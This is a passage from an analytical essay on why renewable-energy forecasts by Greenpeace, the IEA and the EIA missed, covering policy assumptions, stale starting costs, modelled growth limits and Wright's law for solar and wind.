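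The IEA's forecasts were too high for four of the six technologies, the same four on which Greenpeace did worst. The two bodies disagreed about how much of each technology the world would build, but relative to both sets of forecasts, solar panels did best, followed by wind, and ocean energy did worst. A general bias for or against renewables would not produce that ranking. A critic who looked only at ocean energy or concentrating solar could accuse the IEA of wishful thinking about renewables.

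### Why Greenpeace's solar forecast looks better than it was

Greenpeace got the amount of solar power roughly right but greatly underestimated how far its cost would fall. The 2015 study projected that the cost of building a solar plant would fall by 42 percent in ten years. It fell by 71 percent, from $2,140 to $615 per kilowatt in 2024 prices, according to Greenpeace's own review. The study projected a fall of 6 percent for onshore wind and 27 percent for offshore wind, but the actual falls were 53 and 55 percent.

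Greenpeace expected the cost of solar to fall by 42 percent, to 58 percent of its starting level. It fell to 29 percent, so the signed error is −0.70. The error for onshore wind is also −0.70. In both cases the equipment cost about half of what Greenpeace had expected. Cost alone did not determine how much people built, since the world generated more solar power than Greenpeace had forecast and much less wind power.

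Some of Greenpeace's accuracy on solar appears to have been luck. Its scenario assumed strong climate policies and moderately falling prices. Actual policies were weaker and prices collapsed, and the two errors seem to have roughly cancelled out. If panels had cost twice as much, as in the scenario, people would surely have installed fewer of them.

Greenpeace's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on work by Meister Consultants Group, an American firm that compared fifteen years of projections with actual growth. Vorrath reports in *Graph of the Day* that the firm found only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, came close to the actual installed capacity of solar and wind. Greenpeace quoted this in its 2015 summary as proof that its scenario was the most accurate.

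When a technology grows faster than nearly everyone expected, the highest forecast will be the closest, whether or not the forecaster had good reasons for it. A better test is whether the same forecaster also did well on technologies that grew slowly. Greenpeace did not do well on two of these, concentrating solar and ocean energy.

The record of accuracy that Vorrath describes for Greenpeace covers installed solar and wind capacity. That record is little guide to how fast the world will replace boilers, lorries and steelworks. Yet she extends it to Greenpeace's projection that renewables will supply 82 percent of the world's primary energy by 2050, writing that if the record continues, "we're in for a wild ride".

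Greenpeace greatly underestimated even the solar market. In its advanced scenario, the world adds an average of 288 GW of solar panels a year in the 2020s and about 279 GW a year in the period up to 2050. By the IEA's count, the world added more than 600 GW in 2025 alone. Like the IEA, Greenpeace projected roughly flat annual additions, though at a higher level.

The advanced scenario will probably prove too low on solar by 2030. It has 3,725 GW of solar panels in that year, and the IEA's current forecast implies roughly 5,700 GW. Wind is falling short of the scenario, which has 3,064 GW in 2030. IRENA counted 1,291 GW at the end of 2025, so builders would have to add about 355 GW a year for five years. They averaged under 90 GW a year between 2015 and 2025.

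### How an accurate solar forecast ends up inside a bad share

The 2015 summary gives "a renewable energy share of 42% in 2030" without specifying what it is a share of. In the full study, Teske and colleagues specify that it is the share of final energy in the advanced scenario. They also give 33 percent for 2030, which is the share of primary energy in the basic scenario.

Renewables' actual share of final energy has hardly changed. REN21, a network that promotes renewables, put it at 19.1 percent in 2013. The measure that United Nations agencies use to track their energy goal was about 18 percent in 2022. The methods differ a little, but the two figures are not consistent with rapid growth. Nearly half of the 2013 figure was traditional biomass, mostly wood and dung that poor households burn for cooking and heat. Modern renewables alone were 10 percent in 2013, and the IEA put them at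 13 percent in 2023.

Greenpeace's 42 percent includes any remaining traditional biomass, while the IEA's forecast of nearly 20 percent for 2030 excludes it. Adding about five percentage points for traditional biomass to the IEA's figure gives a rough outcome of 25 percent. The signed error in the share would then be ln(25/42) = −0.52.

To split this into supply and demand, we need both totals. In the advanced scenario, world final energy use rises from 326,900 petajoules (PJ) in 2012 to a peak of 355,000 PJ in 2020 and stays there for about a decade, so renewables supply 42 percent of 355,000 PJ in 2030, or about 149,000 PJ. Global energy demand actually grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2023, according to the IEA. If final energy use grows at that rate from 2012 to 2030, it will reach about 412,000 PJ, and 25 percent of that is 103,000 PJ.

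| Estimate for 2030 | Greenpeace | Likely outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable supply | 149,000 PJ | 103,000 PJ | −0.37 |
| Total final energy | 355,000 PJ | 412,000 PJ | +0.15 |
| Renewable share | 42% | 25% | −0.37 − 0.15 = −0.52 |

The missed peak in demand explains just under a third of the error. Greenpeace's review blames governments for failing to cut energy use, and points out that for most of the past decade new solar and wind mainly met extra demand instead of replacing fossil fuels. That's true, but if total demand had matched the forecast exactly, renewables would still have supplied only 29 percent.

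Solar panels do not explain the shortfall. In the advanced scenario they generate 5,067 TWh (18,200 PJ) in 2030, or 5.1 percent of final energy if we ignore grid losses. The IEA's capacity forecast implies something like 6,000 TWh (21,600 PJ), which is 5.2 percent of the larger real total. The supply error for solar would be +0.17 and the demand error +0.15, so the error in solar's share would be about +0.02. Greenpeace could therefore be almost exactly right about solar panels' share of the world's energy and still be wrong by 17 percentage points about the share from all renewables.

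The missing energy was supposed to come from renewable heat and concentrating solar plants. In the advanced scenario, biomass, solar collectors, heat pumps and hydrogen supply 61,000 PJ of renewable heat in 2030, double the 2012 figure and more than three times the output of the solar panels. Heat from solar collectors, the rooftop kind that heats water, grows sixteenfold between 2012 and 2030. The study has 749 GW of collectors in 2020, but the world had about 500 GW. Teske and colleagues had noticed that cheap solar panels combined with electric heat pumps were already hurting the market for collectors. Concentrating solar plants were to supply another 2.6 percent of final energy in 2030 from 635 GW of capacity, but the world has around 7 GW.

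The advanced scenario also requires transport to change quickly. By 2030, electricity meets 14 percent of road transport's energy needs, up from less than 1 percent, and road vehicles use 8 percent less energy in total than in 2012, even though the population and the economy keep growing. That depends on smaller cars and far more public transport as well as electric motors. Greenpeace concedes in its review that progress on mobility and on reducing energy use "remains dangerously slow".

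Greenpeace's electricity forecasts were much more accurate. Interpolating linearly between the study's totals for 2020 and 2030 gives about 32,200 TWh of world generation in 2025. Greenpeace's solar figure is 7.9 percent of that, and the actual share was a little over 8 percent. The advanced scenario put renewables as a whole at 32 percent of electricity in 2020, and the actual share in 2021 was 28.7 percent, a signed error of −0.12. Shares can evidently be forecast with some accuracy. Greenpeace knew roughly how much electricity the world would use, and builders could add solar farms and wind turbines to existing grids without persuading millions of households to replace their heating. Its forecasts were wrong for the parts of the energy system where customers also had to change.

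Smil argues that the change is slow because countries have already paid for the old system. He values the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure at $20 trillion or more, and estimates that China alone spent half a trillion dollars on almost 300 GW of new coal plants between 2001 and 2010, expecting them to run for at least 30 years. Teske and colleagues counted almost as much new coal capacity as new renewable capacity in the decade to 2014. Each of those coal plants makes it harder to raise the renewable share, even when solar panels sell well.

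Smil also points out that coal took about 60 years to go from 5 to 50 percent of the world's energy supply, and natural gas about 55 years to go from 5 to 25 percent. In 2014 he saw no technical or financial reason for renewables to rise any faster. For total energy, this view has held up much better than the advocates' plans.

But Smil was less accurate about components. He wrote that pumping water uphill was the only good way to store electricity on a large scale that decades of work had produced. Battery prices have since fallen by more than 75 percent, by Greenpeace's count, and builders now install batteries on a large scale. Wind and solar supplied about 5 percent of the world's electricity around 2015 and nearly 15 percent in 2024. Coal took 25 years to rise from 5 to 15 percent, but that was its share of all energy, a much larger total than electricity.

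## Can a projection be wrong if it only assumes a policy?

Agencies and advocates defend their missed numbers in much the same way, by saying they weren't predicting anything. The EIA's reference case shows what would happen if Congress left the law alone, but Congress changed it. A renewable energy plan shows what a country could do if it tried, but no country tried hard enough. When the assumed policy doesn't happen, the miss alone doesn't show whether the forecaster's reasoning was sound.

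It is possible to check the defence if someone reruns the same model with the policy that the government actually adopted. The signed error then splits into two parts:

ln(outcome / original) = ln(rerun / original) + ln(outcome / rerun).

The first part is the effect of the policy change, as the model estimates it. The policy assumption cannot excuse the second.

### American wind power after the 2009 stimulus

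The EIA's best evidence is a rerun of this kind. EIA (2016) answered critics who accused the agency of consistently understating wind and solar. They had pointed to its December 2008 outlook, which by the EIA's account projected 44 GW of American wind capacity in 2014. The actual figure was 66 GW. But in February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that, among other things, extended the tax credits for wind by four years. When the EIA updated its outlook in April to include the law, its projection for 2014 rose to 66 GW.

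On those figures, the policy change explains the whole signed error of +0.41. The EIA had also revised its view of the economy, which was in recession. But ACHR News' *EIA Projects Faster Clean Energy Growth With Recovery Act Funds* (2009) reported that the EIA published the update both with and without the stimulus, so the law's effect can be separated from the recession's. Anyone who cites the December figure without mentioning the stimulus is blaming the EIA for not predicting that Congress would pass it.

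The 44 GW probably belongs to a different year, though. *Renewable Generation Technologies* (Gruenspecht, 2016), a set of slides by the EIA's deputy head, quotes a Politico article that gives 44 GW for 2030. A fact sheet from the DPC, the Senate Democrats' policy committee, puts the updated projection for 2012 at 65 GW, 34 GW more than without the stimulus. The projection without the stimulus was therefore 31 GW for 2012, and a jump to 44 GW two years later would be odd with no tax credit. If the 2030 date is right, the original projection for 2014 was nearer 31 GW, its error was about +0.75, and the new law explains even more than the EIA claimed.

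The perfect match in 2014 was partly luck. The updated projection rose only from 65 GW in 2012 to 68 GW in 2030, because the extended credits were due to expire. Actual capacity was rising steadily and happened to pass this nearly flat projection in 2014.

For 2012, two years earlier, the updated projection was 201 TWh of wind generation, but wind farms generated only 141 TWh. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) lists 84 TWh for 2012 under the 2009 outlook, which fits the version without the stimulus, although its notes say the figures come from the update. The total error of +0.51 therefore splits into +0.87 for the new law and −0.36 for everything else. The model overestimated how much the stimulus would increase wind generation by 2012.

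After 2014 the updated projection was too low. Wind farms generated 380 TWh in 2021, but the projected 68 GW would have produced only about 210 TWh on the EIA's assumptions, an error of about +0.6. The EIA could answer that Congress let the wind credit lapse and revived it three times after the stimulus. A fair test has to use outlooks that include the later extensions.

### Five explanations for the EIA's errors

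Gilbert and Sovacool (2016), in *Looking the wrong way*, checked twelve years of EIA projections for six classes of renewable technology and found that most were too low in the medium and long term. They examined five possible explanations, only one of which, the expiry of tax credits, is the EIA's defence.

Another explanation was that the EIA's model misrepresented state mandates, which require utilities to get a certain share of their electricity from renewables. These laws were already in force, so a rule to assume current law does not excuse the error. Gilbert and Sovacool thought that modelling the mandates correctly was perhaps the most important improvement the EIA could make. The other explanations were the projected cost of building plants, flaws in the model's structure, and an assumption about co-firing, which means burning biomass such as wood alongside coal. In a model where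 coal plants produce a lot of renewable electricity this way, fewer new wind and solar farms are needed to meet the same mandates.

In its 2016 review, the EIA found little support for the charge of consistent underestimation, particularly after accounting for the current-law rule. It admitted that, like many others, it had not anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs. Gilbert accused the agency of choosing data that made it look good, according to Briggs (2016) in *EIA, Me, and the Art of Being Wrong*, a blog post for a clean-energy trade group.

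The trade group's research arm was also inaccurate when it claimed that the EIA always underestimated renewables. The EIA later found that 16 percent of its wind projections and 20 percent of its solar projections had been too high.

In December 2015 Congress extended the credits for wind and solar. The 2015 outlook came out before the extension and the 2016 outlook after it, so comparing their projections for 2021 shows how much of the error disappeared.

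| EIA outlook | Tax credits assumed | Wind in 2021 | Signed error | Solar in 2021 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Wind credit ends in 2012 | 199 TWh | +0.65 | 19 TWh | +2.17 |
| 2015 | Before the December 2015 extension | 232 TWh | +0.49 | 52 TWh | +1.14 |
| 2016 | With the extension | 434 TWh | −0.13 | 115 TWh | +0.35 |
| 2017 | With the extension | 379 TWh | 0.00 | 102 TWh | +0.47 |
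| Outcome | | 380 TWh | | 164 TWh | |

The EIA's defence is strong for wind. Its projection became slightly too high once it included the extension, and the following year's was almost exactly right. The 2016 outlook also assumed that the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on power-station emissions, would take effect in 2022, but the plan never did.

The solar error fell by 0.79, or about 70 percent, between the 2015 and 2016 outlooks. The extension can explain at most that much, because the EIA also lowered its solar cost assumptions in 2016 and had another year of data. Most of the remaining +0.35 must have other causes. State policy may account for a little of it, since the EIA left out some states' newest targets, including those of Oregon and New York.

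The EIA also estimated how much wind capacity developers would build if Congress made the wind tax credit permanent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (2012), the EIA projected that annual additions would peak at 4 GW around 2030 in that case. American wind generation roughly doubled between 2014 and 2021, which implies that developers added something like 9 GW a year. The comparison isn't exact, because Congress never made the credit permanent and developers hurry to build before a temporary one expires. But a pessimistic assumption about tax credits doesn't easily explain such a low estimate.

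### Forecasts without the excuse

If assuming fixed policy caused all of the underestimation, forecasts that allow for likely policy changes should be too high about as often as too low. The IEA's five-year renewables forecasts and BNEF's solar forecasts allow for such changes, and most were still too low.

The EIA also publishes forecasts in its monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook, which covers the current year and the next. In January 2016 it expected renewable generation in the power sector to grow by 9.5 percent that year. Retrofit Magazine reports actual growth of 12.6 percent for renewable electricity, or 17.3 percent without hydropower. Congress had extended the tax credits a few weeks before the forecast, so an unexpected change in federal law can hardly explain the underestimate. Blue and Green Tomorrow's *EIA's short-term forecasts for renewables underestimate actual growth* (2015)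 describes similar underestimates in the forecasts for 2015, with exceptions in some months.

These errors are small. The signed error for total renewable generation in 2016 is +0.03, and one year's rainfall can change hydropower output by more than that. They are weak evidence of a low bias in the EIA's short-term forecasts, while the IEA's five-year forecasts are much stronger evidence.

Solar specialists also underestimated solar power. A participant in a 1995 study that forecast the world's solar capacity in 2010 recalls in illuminem that its most optimistic scenario was 11.3 GW. Actual capacity was about 40 GW, an error of +1.26. He attributes the growth to supportive policies and Chinese investment in factories, so policy explains part of this error as well.

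Hoekstra, who drew the chart of the IEA's flat solar projections, has pointed out that if new policy explains every miss, governments must have added large unplanned subsidies every year. He told pv magazine that this was not always the case. It was nearly the case for American wind, since Congress kept reviving the credit. That explanation is much less plausible for solar power worldwide, where the IEA's projections were too low in almost every edition.

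### The chart of failed renewable forecasts

Advocates have faced the same kind of criticism as the agencies. JP Morgan's annual energy paper included a chart, inspired by Smil's work, of overly ambitious forecasts for renewables in the United States. Each forecast rose steeply towards a large share of primary energy, while the actual share stayed low. In RenewEconomy's *Did renewable forecasts really fail?*, Ketan Joshi, a climate and energy consultant, tried to trace every forecast in the chart.

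Joshi could not find the source of two of the forecasts in the chart. One was a claim by the Danish physicist Bent Sørensen that renewables would supply 50 percent by 2000. The other was a forecast by a "Clinton Presidential Advisory Panel", a name he found only in copies of the chart.

The ones he could trace were targets, scenarios or explorations of what was technically possible:

| Line in the chart | What Joshi found |
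|---|---|
| Lovins, 1976 | A path labelled as an alternative, illustrative future |
| Carter administration | A goal of 20 percent by 2000 for all renewables, which the chart labelled as solar only |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1995 | "Thought experiments" about deep cuts in emissions |
| Google, 2008 | A plan for nearly ending the use of coal and oil in American power stations by 2030 |
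| National Renewable Energy Laboratory | The highest of three scenarios for 2030 |
| Mark Jacobson, 2020 | A path to 80 percent by 2030 |

In the laboratory's scenarios, renewables supplied 15 percent of American energy under business as usual, 22 percent with higher payments for renewable power and 28 percent with more research. The chart used the 28 percent figure. The 15 percent figure comes closest of the three to what the laboratory expected without new policy. Jacobson called his own path "a graph of what we need to happen" to limit warming to 1.5°C.

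Joshi is right that the chart's title was misleading. But he advocates climate action himself, and he does not apply his rule evenly. He excuses the advocates' scenarios, including Jacobson's, because their authors did not call them forecasts. Yet he cites the IEA's business-as-usual figures as real forecasts that went wrong, while noting that the IEA denies they are forecasts. By the same rule, he should excuse the IEA's figures too.

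The advocates' defence is also harder to test than the EIA's. Congress passed the stimulus, so the EIA could put it into its model and compare the result with what people built. No government carried out Jacobson's plan or Google's, so nobody can say whether either would have worked.

A plan with a deadline also contains some claims about the world that can be wrong even if nobody adopts the plan. One is Greenpeace's estimate of future solar costs, which was far too high. Similarly, when Gore called carbon-free electricity within a decade achievable, he was judging how fast a country can build power lines and power stations.

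### How people use the reference case

Many readers treat the reference case as a forecast. The environmental group NRDC, in its post *Preliminary Renewables Forecast from AEO 2010 Early Version*, called the Annual Energy Outlook the most frequently cited domestic energy forecast, then warned that it assumes current law. The engineers' society ASME, in *Missing the Mark on Renewables* (2021), likewise described the EIA's outlooks from 1979 to 2015 as forecasts. Those outlooks projected that renewables would supply between 8.1 and 15.6 percent of American electricity in 2020, but the actual share was about 20 percent.

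Opponents of renewables have also criticized projections for their policy assumptions. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group, complained that the "forecasts" in the 2025 outlook depended on the Biden administration's subsidies. Earlier critics had complained of bias in the opposite direction.

The EIA has become more insistent over time that its projections are not predictions. In 2016, a week after the campaign group Oil Change International criticised people for reading the EIA's projections as predictions, the agency called its new outlook "a projection, not a prediction". The 2022 Retrospective described the projections as what the EIA believed "would happen" under its assumptions, but the newest edition changes this to "could happen". The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renames the reference case the Counterfactual Baseline and warns readers not to regard it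 as the most likely case.

The new name should reduce misreading, but it does not help the people who have to plan with the numbers. The EIA lists governments, industry and trade associations among its users. A utility deciding whether to build a gas plant needs to know what will probably happen, and the EIA does not say which of its 11 cases is most likely. It helps a little that the EIA now publishes the typical size of its past errors, using a method from Kaack and colleagues.

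The warning also leaves open how to judge the non-policy parts of the projection. The EIA takes the law as given, but it estimates the cost of solar panels, the response of developers and the growth of demand. If "could happen" also covers these estimates, almost no outcome would count as an error.

### When frozen policy runs high

The policy assumption can explain nearly all of the EIA's error for American wind. For American solar, it can explain perhaps half of the error, and no more than about 70 percent in the one pair of outlooks that allows a test. Nobody outside the IEA can rerun its old Outlooks, but the policy assumption probably explains a smaller share of the IEA's solar error, because its forecasts and even its net-zero scenario underestimated solar.

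For the advocates, the missing policies could explain most of the gap in the share of total energy. But this is an untestable upper limit, and it assumes the plans were feasible.

A current-law projection is too low for a technology only while governments keep adding support for it, and it becomes too high when they withdraw that support. The EIA's April 2025 outlook included the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies, as Synapse Energy's *AEO 2025 highlights the importance of federal-level electricity policies* describes. Congress cut back many of those subsidies that July.

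Solar projections may offer an earlier example. The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power* found that the EIA's outlooks since 1979 swung from optimism about solar to strong pessimism and back to optimism. The early optimistic outlooks date from the Carter administration, which had ambitious goals for renewables that the Reagan administration dropped.

The 2026 outlook could go wrong in the same way. Its baseline assumes that federal emission standards for cars stay in place, though the Trump administration proposed in 2025 to repeal them. The model projects that battery-electric vehicles will make up 40 to 46 percent of American cars and light trucks in 2050 with the standards and about 18 percent without them. If the standards are repealed and the rest of the model is right, the EIA's signed error for electric cars will be between −0.8 and −0.9.

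## Why did the models behind the official projections run low?

Policy explains only part of the errors. The rest must come from how the models treat the initial cost of panels, how fast that cost falls, how buyers respond, or limits on how much solar power can be built in the model.

### Falling costs and flat sales

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law is

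c = c0 (Q/Q0)^(−b),

where Q is the number of units ever produced, c0 is the unit cost when that number was Q0, and b determines how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A b of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20 percent. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast costs best.

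In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the American energy researcher Jonathan Koomey questioned the flat sales projections on Hoekstra's chart, since the law implies that panels would keep getting cheaper. The world had about 500 GW of solar panels at the end of 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would bring the total to 2,500 GW, which is about 2.3 doublings. The cost would then fall by 40 percent at a learning rate of 20 percent, and by almost half at 25 percent, the top of Koomey's range for solar panels.

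Koomey also questioned why growth should stop in the IEA's central scenario, which at the time assumed that governments would renew expiring policies. If policy had caused the past growth, as the IEA believed, he did not see why growth should stop while the policies continued. In the 2017 Outlook, renewing existing policies nearly doubled annual solar installations in 2040, and stronger climate policies roughly doubled them again. From this comparison, he concluded that policy was the main driver of solar power in the IEA's projections, and perhaps the only one.

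His argument does not depend on Wright's law. Under the main alternative, a generalised form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, however much people build. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put that rate at 12 percent a year for solar panels since 1990. Twenty more years at 12 percent would cut the cost by 92 percent, which makes flat sales even harder to explain.

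The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* defends the projections by arguing that cheap electricity is not always valuable. Solar farms in the same region all produce at midday, so each new one faces more competition. The agency's 2018 Outlook therefore adjusted the levelised cost (a plant's lifetime cost per unit of electricity) for the value of that electricity to the grid. It projected that solar power in India would become cheaper than coal power by 2025. But after 2030, with solar above 10 percent of the supply, it would become less competitive even as its cost kept falling. The IEA also cited onshore wind, where annual additions had fallen from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years even though power from new wind farms cost about 30 percent less than power from large solar farms in 2017.

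The argument about value is sound for a grid with a lot of solar power, but it does not fit the flat projection well. Worldwide, 2,500 GW of panels would generate about 3,250 TWh a year, roughly a tenth of all the electricity generated in 2025 and a smaller share of what people will use in 2040. Most countries would reach the share at which the IEA expected trouble in India only late in the period, if at all, yet the projected growth in annual additions stopped almost immediately.

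The IEA also thought continued exponential growth would require implausible amounts of construction. The market had grown 27 percent a year for five years, and at that rate it would exceed 2,100 GW a year in 2030. The existing goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year. Starting from the 97 GW added in 2017, growth of 27 percent a year gives 656 GW in 2025, and BNEF counted 655 GW. The match is partly luck, because growth was uneven, and the IEA was almost certainly right that the market won't reach 2,100 GW a year in 2030. But its warning that the market "may stagnate or decline" without stronger policies was a poor guide to the eight years after 2017.

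Koomey's argument predicts the direction of the error but not its size. Even if halving the price quadrupled annual sales, which is a strong response, annual additions would have reached only about 200 GW in 2025, less than a third of the actual figure. This calculation starts from 500 GW of installed capacity and 100 GW of annual additions, and assumes a learning rate of 20 percent. Probably buyers responded even more strongly, costs fell faster, and governments did more. Buyers may also respond abruptly. Few utilities will choose solar power without a subsidy while it costs a little more than coal power, but many will once it costs a little less.

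### Limits on growth and on the share of variable power

Koomey suspected that the IEA's model might contain an arbitrary limit on the share of electricity that wind and solar could supply, though he pointed out that such a limit should not take effect as soon as a projection begins. His suspicion came from his work on an earlier study of the EIA's model at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

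Osborn, Wood and colleagues (2001) reran the EIA's model from the 1999 outlook with looser restrictions on wind power. Each year the model gives a share of the market to the cheapest technologies. It then raises the cost of wind power, or caps its growth, to represent the scarcity of good sites, the expense of expanding factories quickly and the difficulty of keeping a grid stable when the wind drops.

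These restrictions made little difference to the reference case, where wind was too expensive to grow much anyway. But *A sensitivity analysis of the treatment of wind energy* reports that they made an enormous difference when the researchers assumed that power companies had to buy permits for their carbon emissions at $100 a ton.

| Version of the EIA's model, with $100 carbon permits | American wind capacity in 2020 |
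|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15 GW |
| All the restrictions studied removed | 168 GW |
| The same, with power lines between regions | 214 GW |
| Outcome, without a national carbon price | about 120 GW |

Osborn and colleagues did not consider the higher figures reasonable projections, because some physical limits exist. But the restrictions kept modelled wind at 15 GW under a policy that should have strongly favoured it, and builders later installed eight times as much with weaker support.

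A limit matters only when a technology becomes cheap enough to reach it. Wind did not become cheap enough in the EIA's 1999 reference case, so the limits in the EIA's model cannot explain why that projection was low, though they might explain some of the later errors. The limits distort scenarios with strong climate policy more than business-as-usual ones. If the IEA's model had similar limits, they could help explain why its net-zero scenario was too low on solar, but nobody has published a comparable test of that model.

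Modellers have a good reason to cap the speed of construction or set a floor below which costs cannot fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains it for integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and inform the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Many of these models search for the cheapest path over several decades, taking future costs into account from the start. If building solar panels makes later panels cheaper, the cheapest path without such limits may be to build an impossible number right away.

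Nobody knows where the real limits are, so modellers have to guess. Way and colleagues point out that these guesses always lead to higher projected costs and less projected deployment. Even random mistakes in setting the limits would therefore produce a systematic bias.

Some restrictions remain in use. The EIA's documentation for its 2025 outlook still has a section on short-term cost adjustment factors for solar power.

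### Out-of-date starting costs

A cost projection can be too high because it starts too high or because it falls too slowly. If the starting cost is s times the true cost, and the projected cost falls more slowly than the true one by d a year in logarithms, the signed error of the cost after h years is

−(ln s + d × h).

The effect of a bad starting cost stays the same over time, while the effect of a slow decline keeps growing.

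Solar costs have fallen so fast that recent data can be badly out of date. Way and colleagues found that the investment cost of solar systems fell by 15 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. At that rate, a three-year-old figure is 63 percent too high. Xiao, Junne and colleagues (2021) point out in *Plummeting costs of renewables* that modellers need time to collect data, build a model and get the results through review. Reviewers also object to cost estimates that look unrealistically low, which gives researchers a reason to be cautious.

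Xiao and colleagues compared the costs in 21 scenario studies with what developers paid. About half of the scenarios assumed more than the actual 2018 average for a large solar farm, which was $1,210 per kilowatt. Unofficial studies also assumed high costs. Jacobson's 2017 plan for 139 countries had the highest average solar cost after 2020, around $2,000 per kilowatt, with little further decline. The lowest costs came from the university in Finland where Lopez and Breyer work. Xiao and colleagues work at the German Aerospace Center, which did the modelling for Greenpeace.

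Baumgärtner and Farmer ran the most detailed test of starting costs. They compared the 2040 costs of American solar and wind farms in the scenarios behind the IPCC's latest assessment with their own statistical forecast. Because costs depend on how much people build, they adjusted the forecast to the world capacity in each scenario. Their main text describes about 570 scenarios from 13 models, while their supplement lists 741 for solar and 516 for wind.

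For solar, 85 percent of the scenarios had costs above the median forecast, compared with about half in an unbiased set. For wind, 38 percent were above, so the models were not too pessimistic about wind costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer then corrected the scenarios' 2020 costs. If a scenario's 2020 cost was 50 percent too high, they cut its 2040 cost by a third and left the percentage decline unchanged. After this correction, only 25 percent of the solar scenarios were above the median forecast, so most of them now looked slightly optimistic.

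Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that the discrepancy probably came from old data rather than the way the models work. But many of the scenarios date from before 2020, so their starting cost for 2020 was already a projection. Correcting that cost removes both the effect of old data and the effect of any slow decline the models projected for the years before 2020. The test also compares the scenarios with another forecast, not with actual costs in 2040.

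The EIA's model had stale costs too, according to its critics. In *Unmoored from Facts, Will EIA Projections Become Reality?*, RMI complains that the agency's cost estimates for renewables in 2022 looked like market data from 2015. RMI campaigns for clean energy, but independent evidence also suggests that the EIA's inputs needed work. Synapse Energy's *AEO Renewables Working Group Meeting February 9 2016* (2016) records that a consultant gave the EIA an initial wind cost of $2,192 per kilowatt for its 2016 outlook. After meeting with outside experts, the agency switched to data from recent projects and lowered the figure to $1,770. That probably helped the 2016 outlook come close on wind, so the tax credit extension may not explain the whole improvement.

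Outdated cost assumptions cannot be the main cause of the IEA's errors. Xiao and colleagues found that the 2018 Outlook assumed a 2020 solar cost about $300 per kilowatt lower than the 2017 edition had, and brought its onshore wind costs into line with the market. But Koomey criticised both editions, and the flat projections continued.

### Costs that fell faster than expected

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast solar costs would fall from 2010 to 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. Costs actually fell 15 percent a year, which brings them to about 20 percent of their starting level in ten years. The average projection leaves them at 77 percent, which is nearly four times too high, a signed error of −1.4. Even a projection of 6 percent would have been 2.7 times too high.

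This is better evidence of slow projected declines than Baumgärtner and Farmer's test, because it compares rates of decline from the same starting year and uses actual costs. It also shows how widely the projections agreed, since none of the nearly 3,000 reached half the true rate. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would therefore not give a better picture of the uncertainty.

The models ran low partly because they assumed floor costs, levels below which a technology's cost could not fall. Way and colleagues found that real solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors that modellers set between 1997 and 2020, and they knew of no evidence for such floors. A floor can be reasonable when there is evidence for it, and Farmer, one of Way's co-authors, now forecasts one for wind. In their 2026 paper, he and Baumgärtner find that turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper every year,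 while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total, so the two expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour.

Energy technology experts also expected costs to fall too slowly. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six technologies with estimates and uncertainty ranges that experts had given in surveys, and with forecasts based on Wright's and Moore's laws. The experts' ranges were too narrow, and the actual costs fell outside them much more often than outside the statistical ranges.

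But the statistical forecasts were also too high. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the median forecasts exceeded the actual costs for five of the six technologies. The statistical misses are the best evidence that some of the error was bad luck, since institutional caution doesn't affect a formula fitted to past prices. The six technologies are related, though, so five misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than five independent ones. Laura Diaz Anadon, the study's senior researcher, made a similar point when she called for tests on more technologies and other periods.

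Other surveys became outdated just as quickly. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind experts in 2020 expected future costs to be about 50 percent lower than experts had predicted in 2015. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to battery prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, in line with the IEA. Prices reached that level in 2024.

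Wright's law did better than most of the alternatives. Way and colleagues report that a forecast made with it in 2010 was far more accurate about solar costs in 2020 than any projection from the IEA or the climate models. They also tested it on about 6,000 past forecasts for 50 technologies, and its error estimates were good. Farmer co-wrote this study, the one by Nagy and colleagues and the one with Baumgärtner, so much of the evidence for the approach comes from one research group. Forecasts also depend on how modellers apply learning. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, shows that equally defensible models can give quite different costs from the same learning rate.

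The models were also too optimistic about solar power's competitors. Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, argues that modellers expected other technologies to become cheaper than they did, and did not foresee that some would become more expensive. Way and colleagues give the examples of nuclear power, which has become more expensive, and carbon capture and storage, whose cost has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use. A model that picks the cheapest options will project too little solar power if it overestimates the cost of solar or underestimates the cost of nuclear and carbon capture, and these models did both.

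Solar and wind benefited from a fall in interest rates that few modellers could have predicted. Renewable plants have no fuel bill, so most of their cost is the money developers borrow to build them. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that changes in financing account for 40 percent of the fall in the cost of solar and onshore wind power since the start of the century. A projection could therefore run low because it assumed interest rates that were too high, even if its assumptions about the technology were sound.

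### Subsidies in one country, cheaper panels in another

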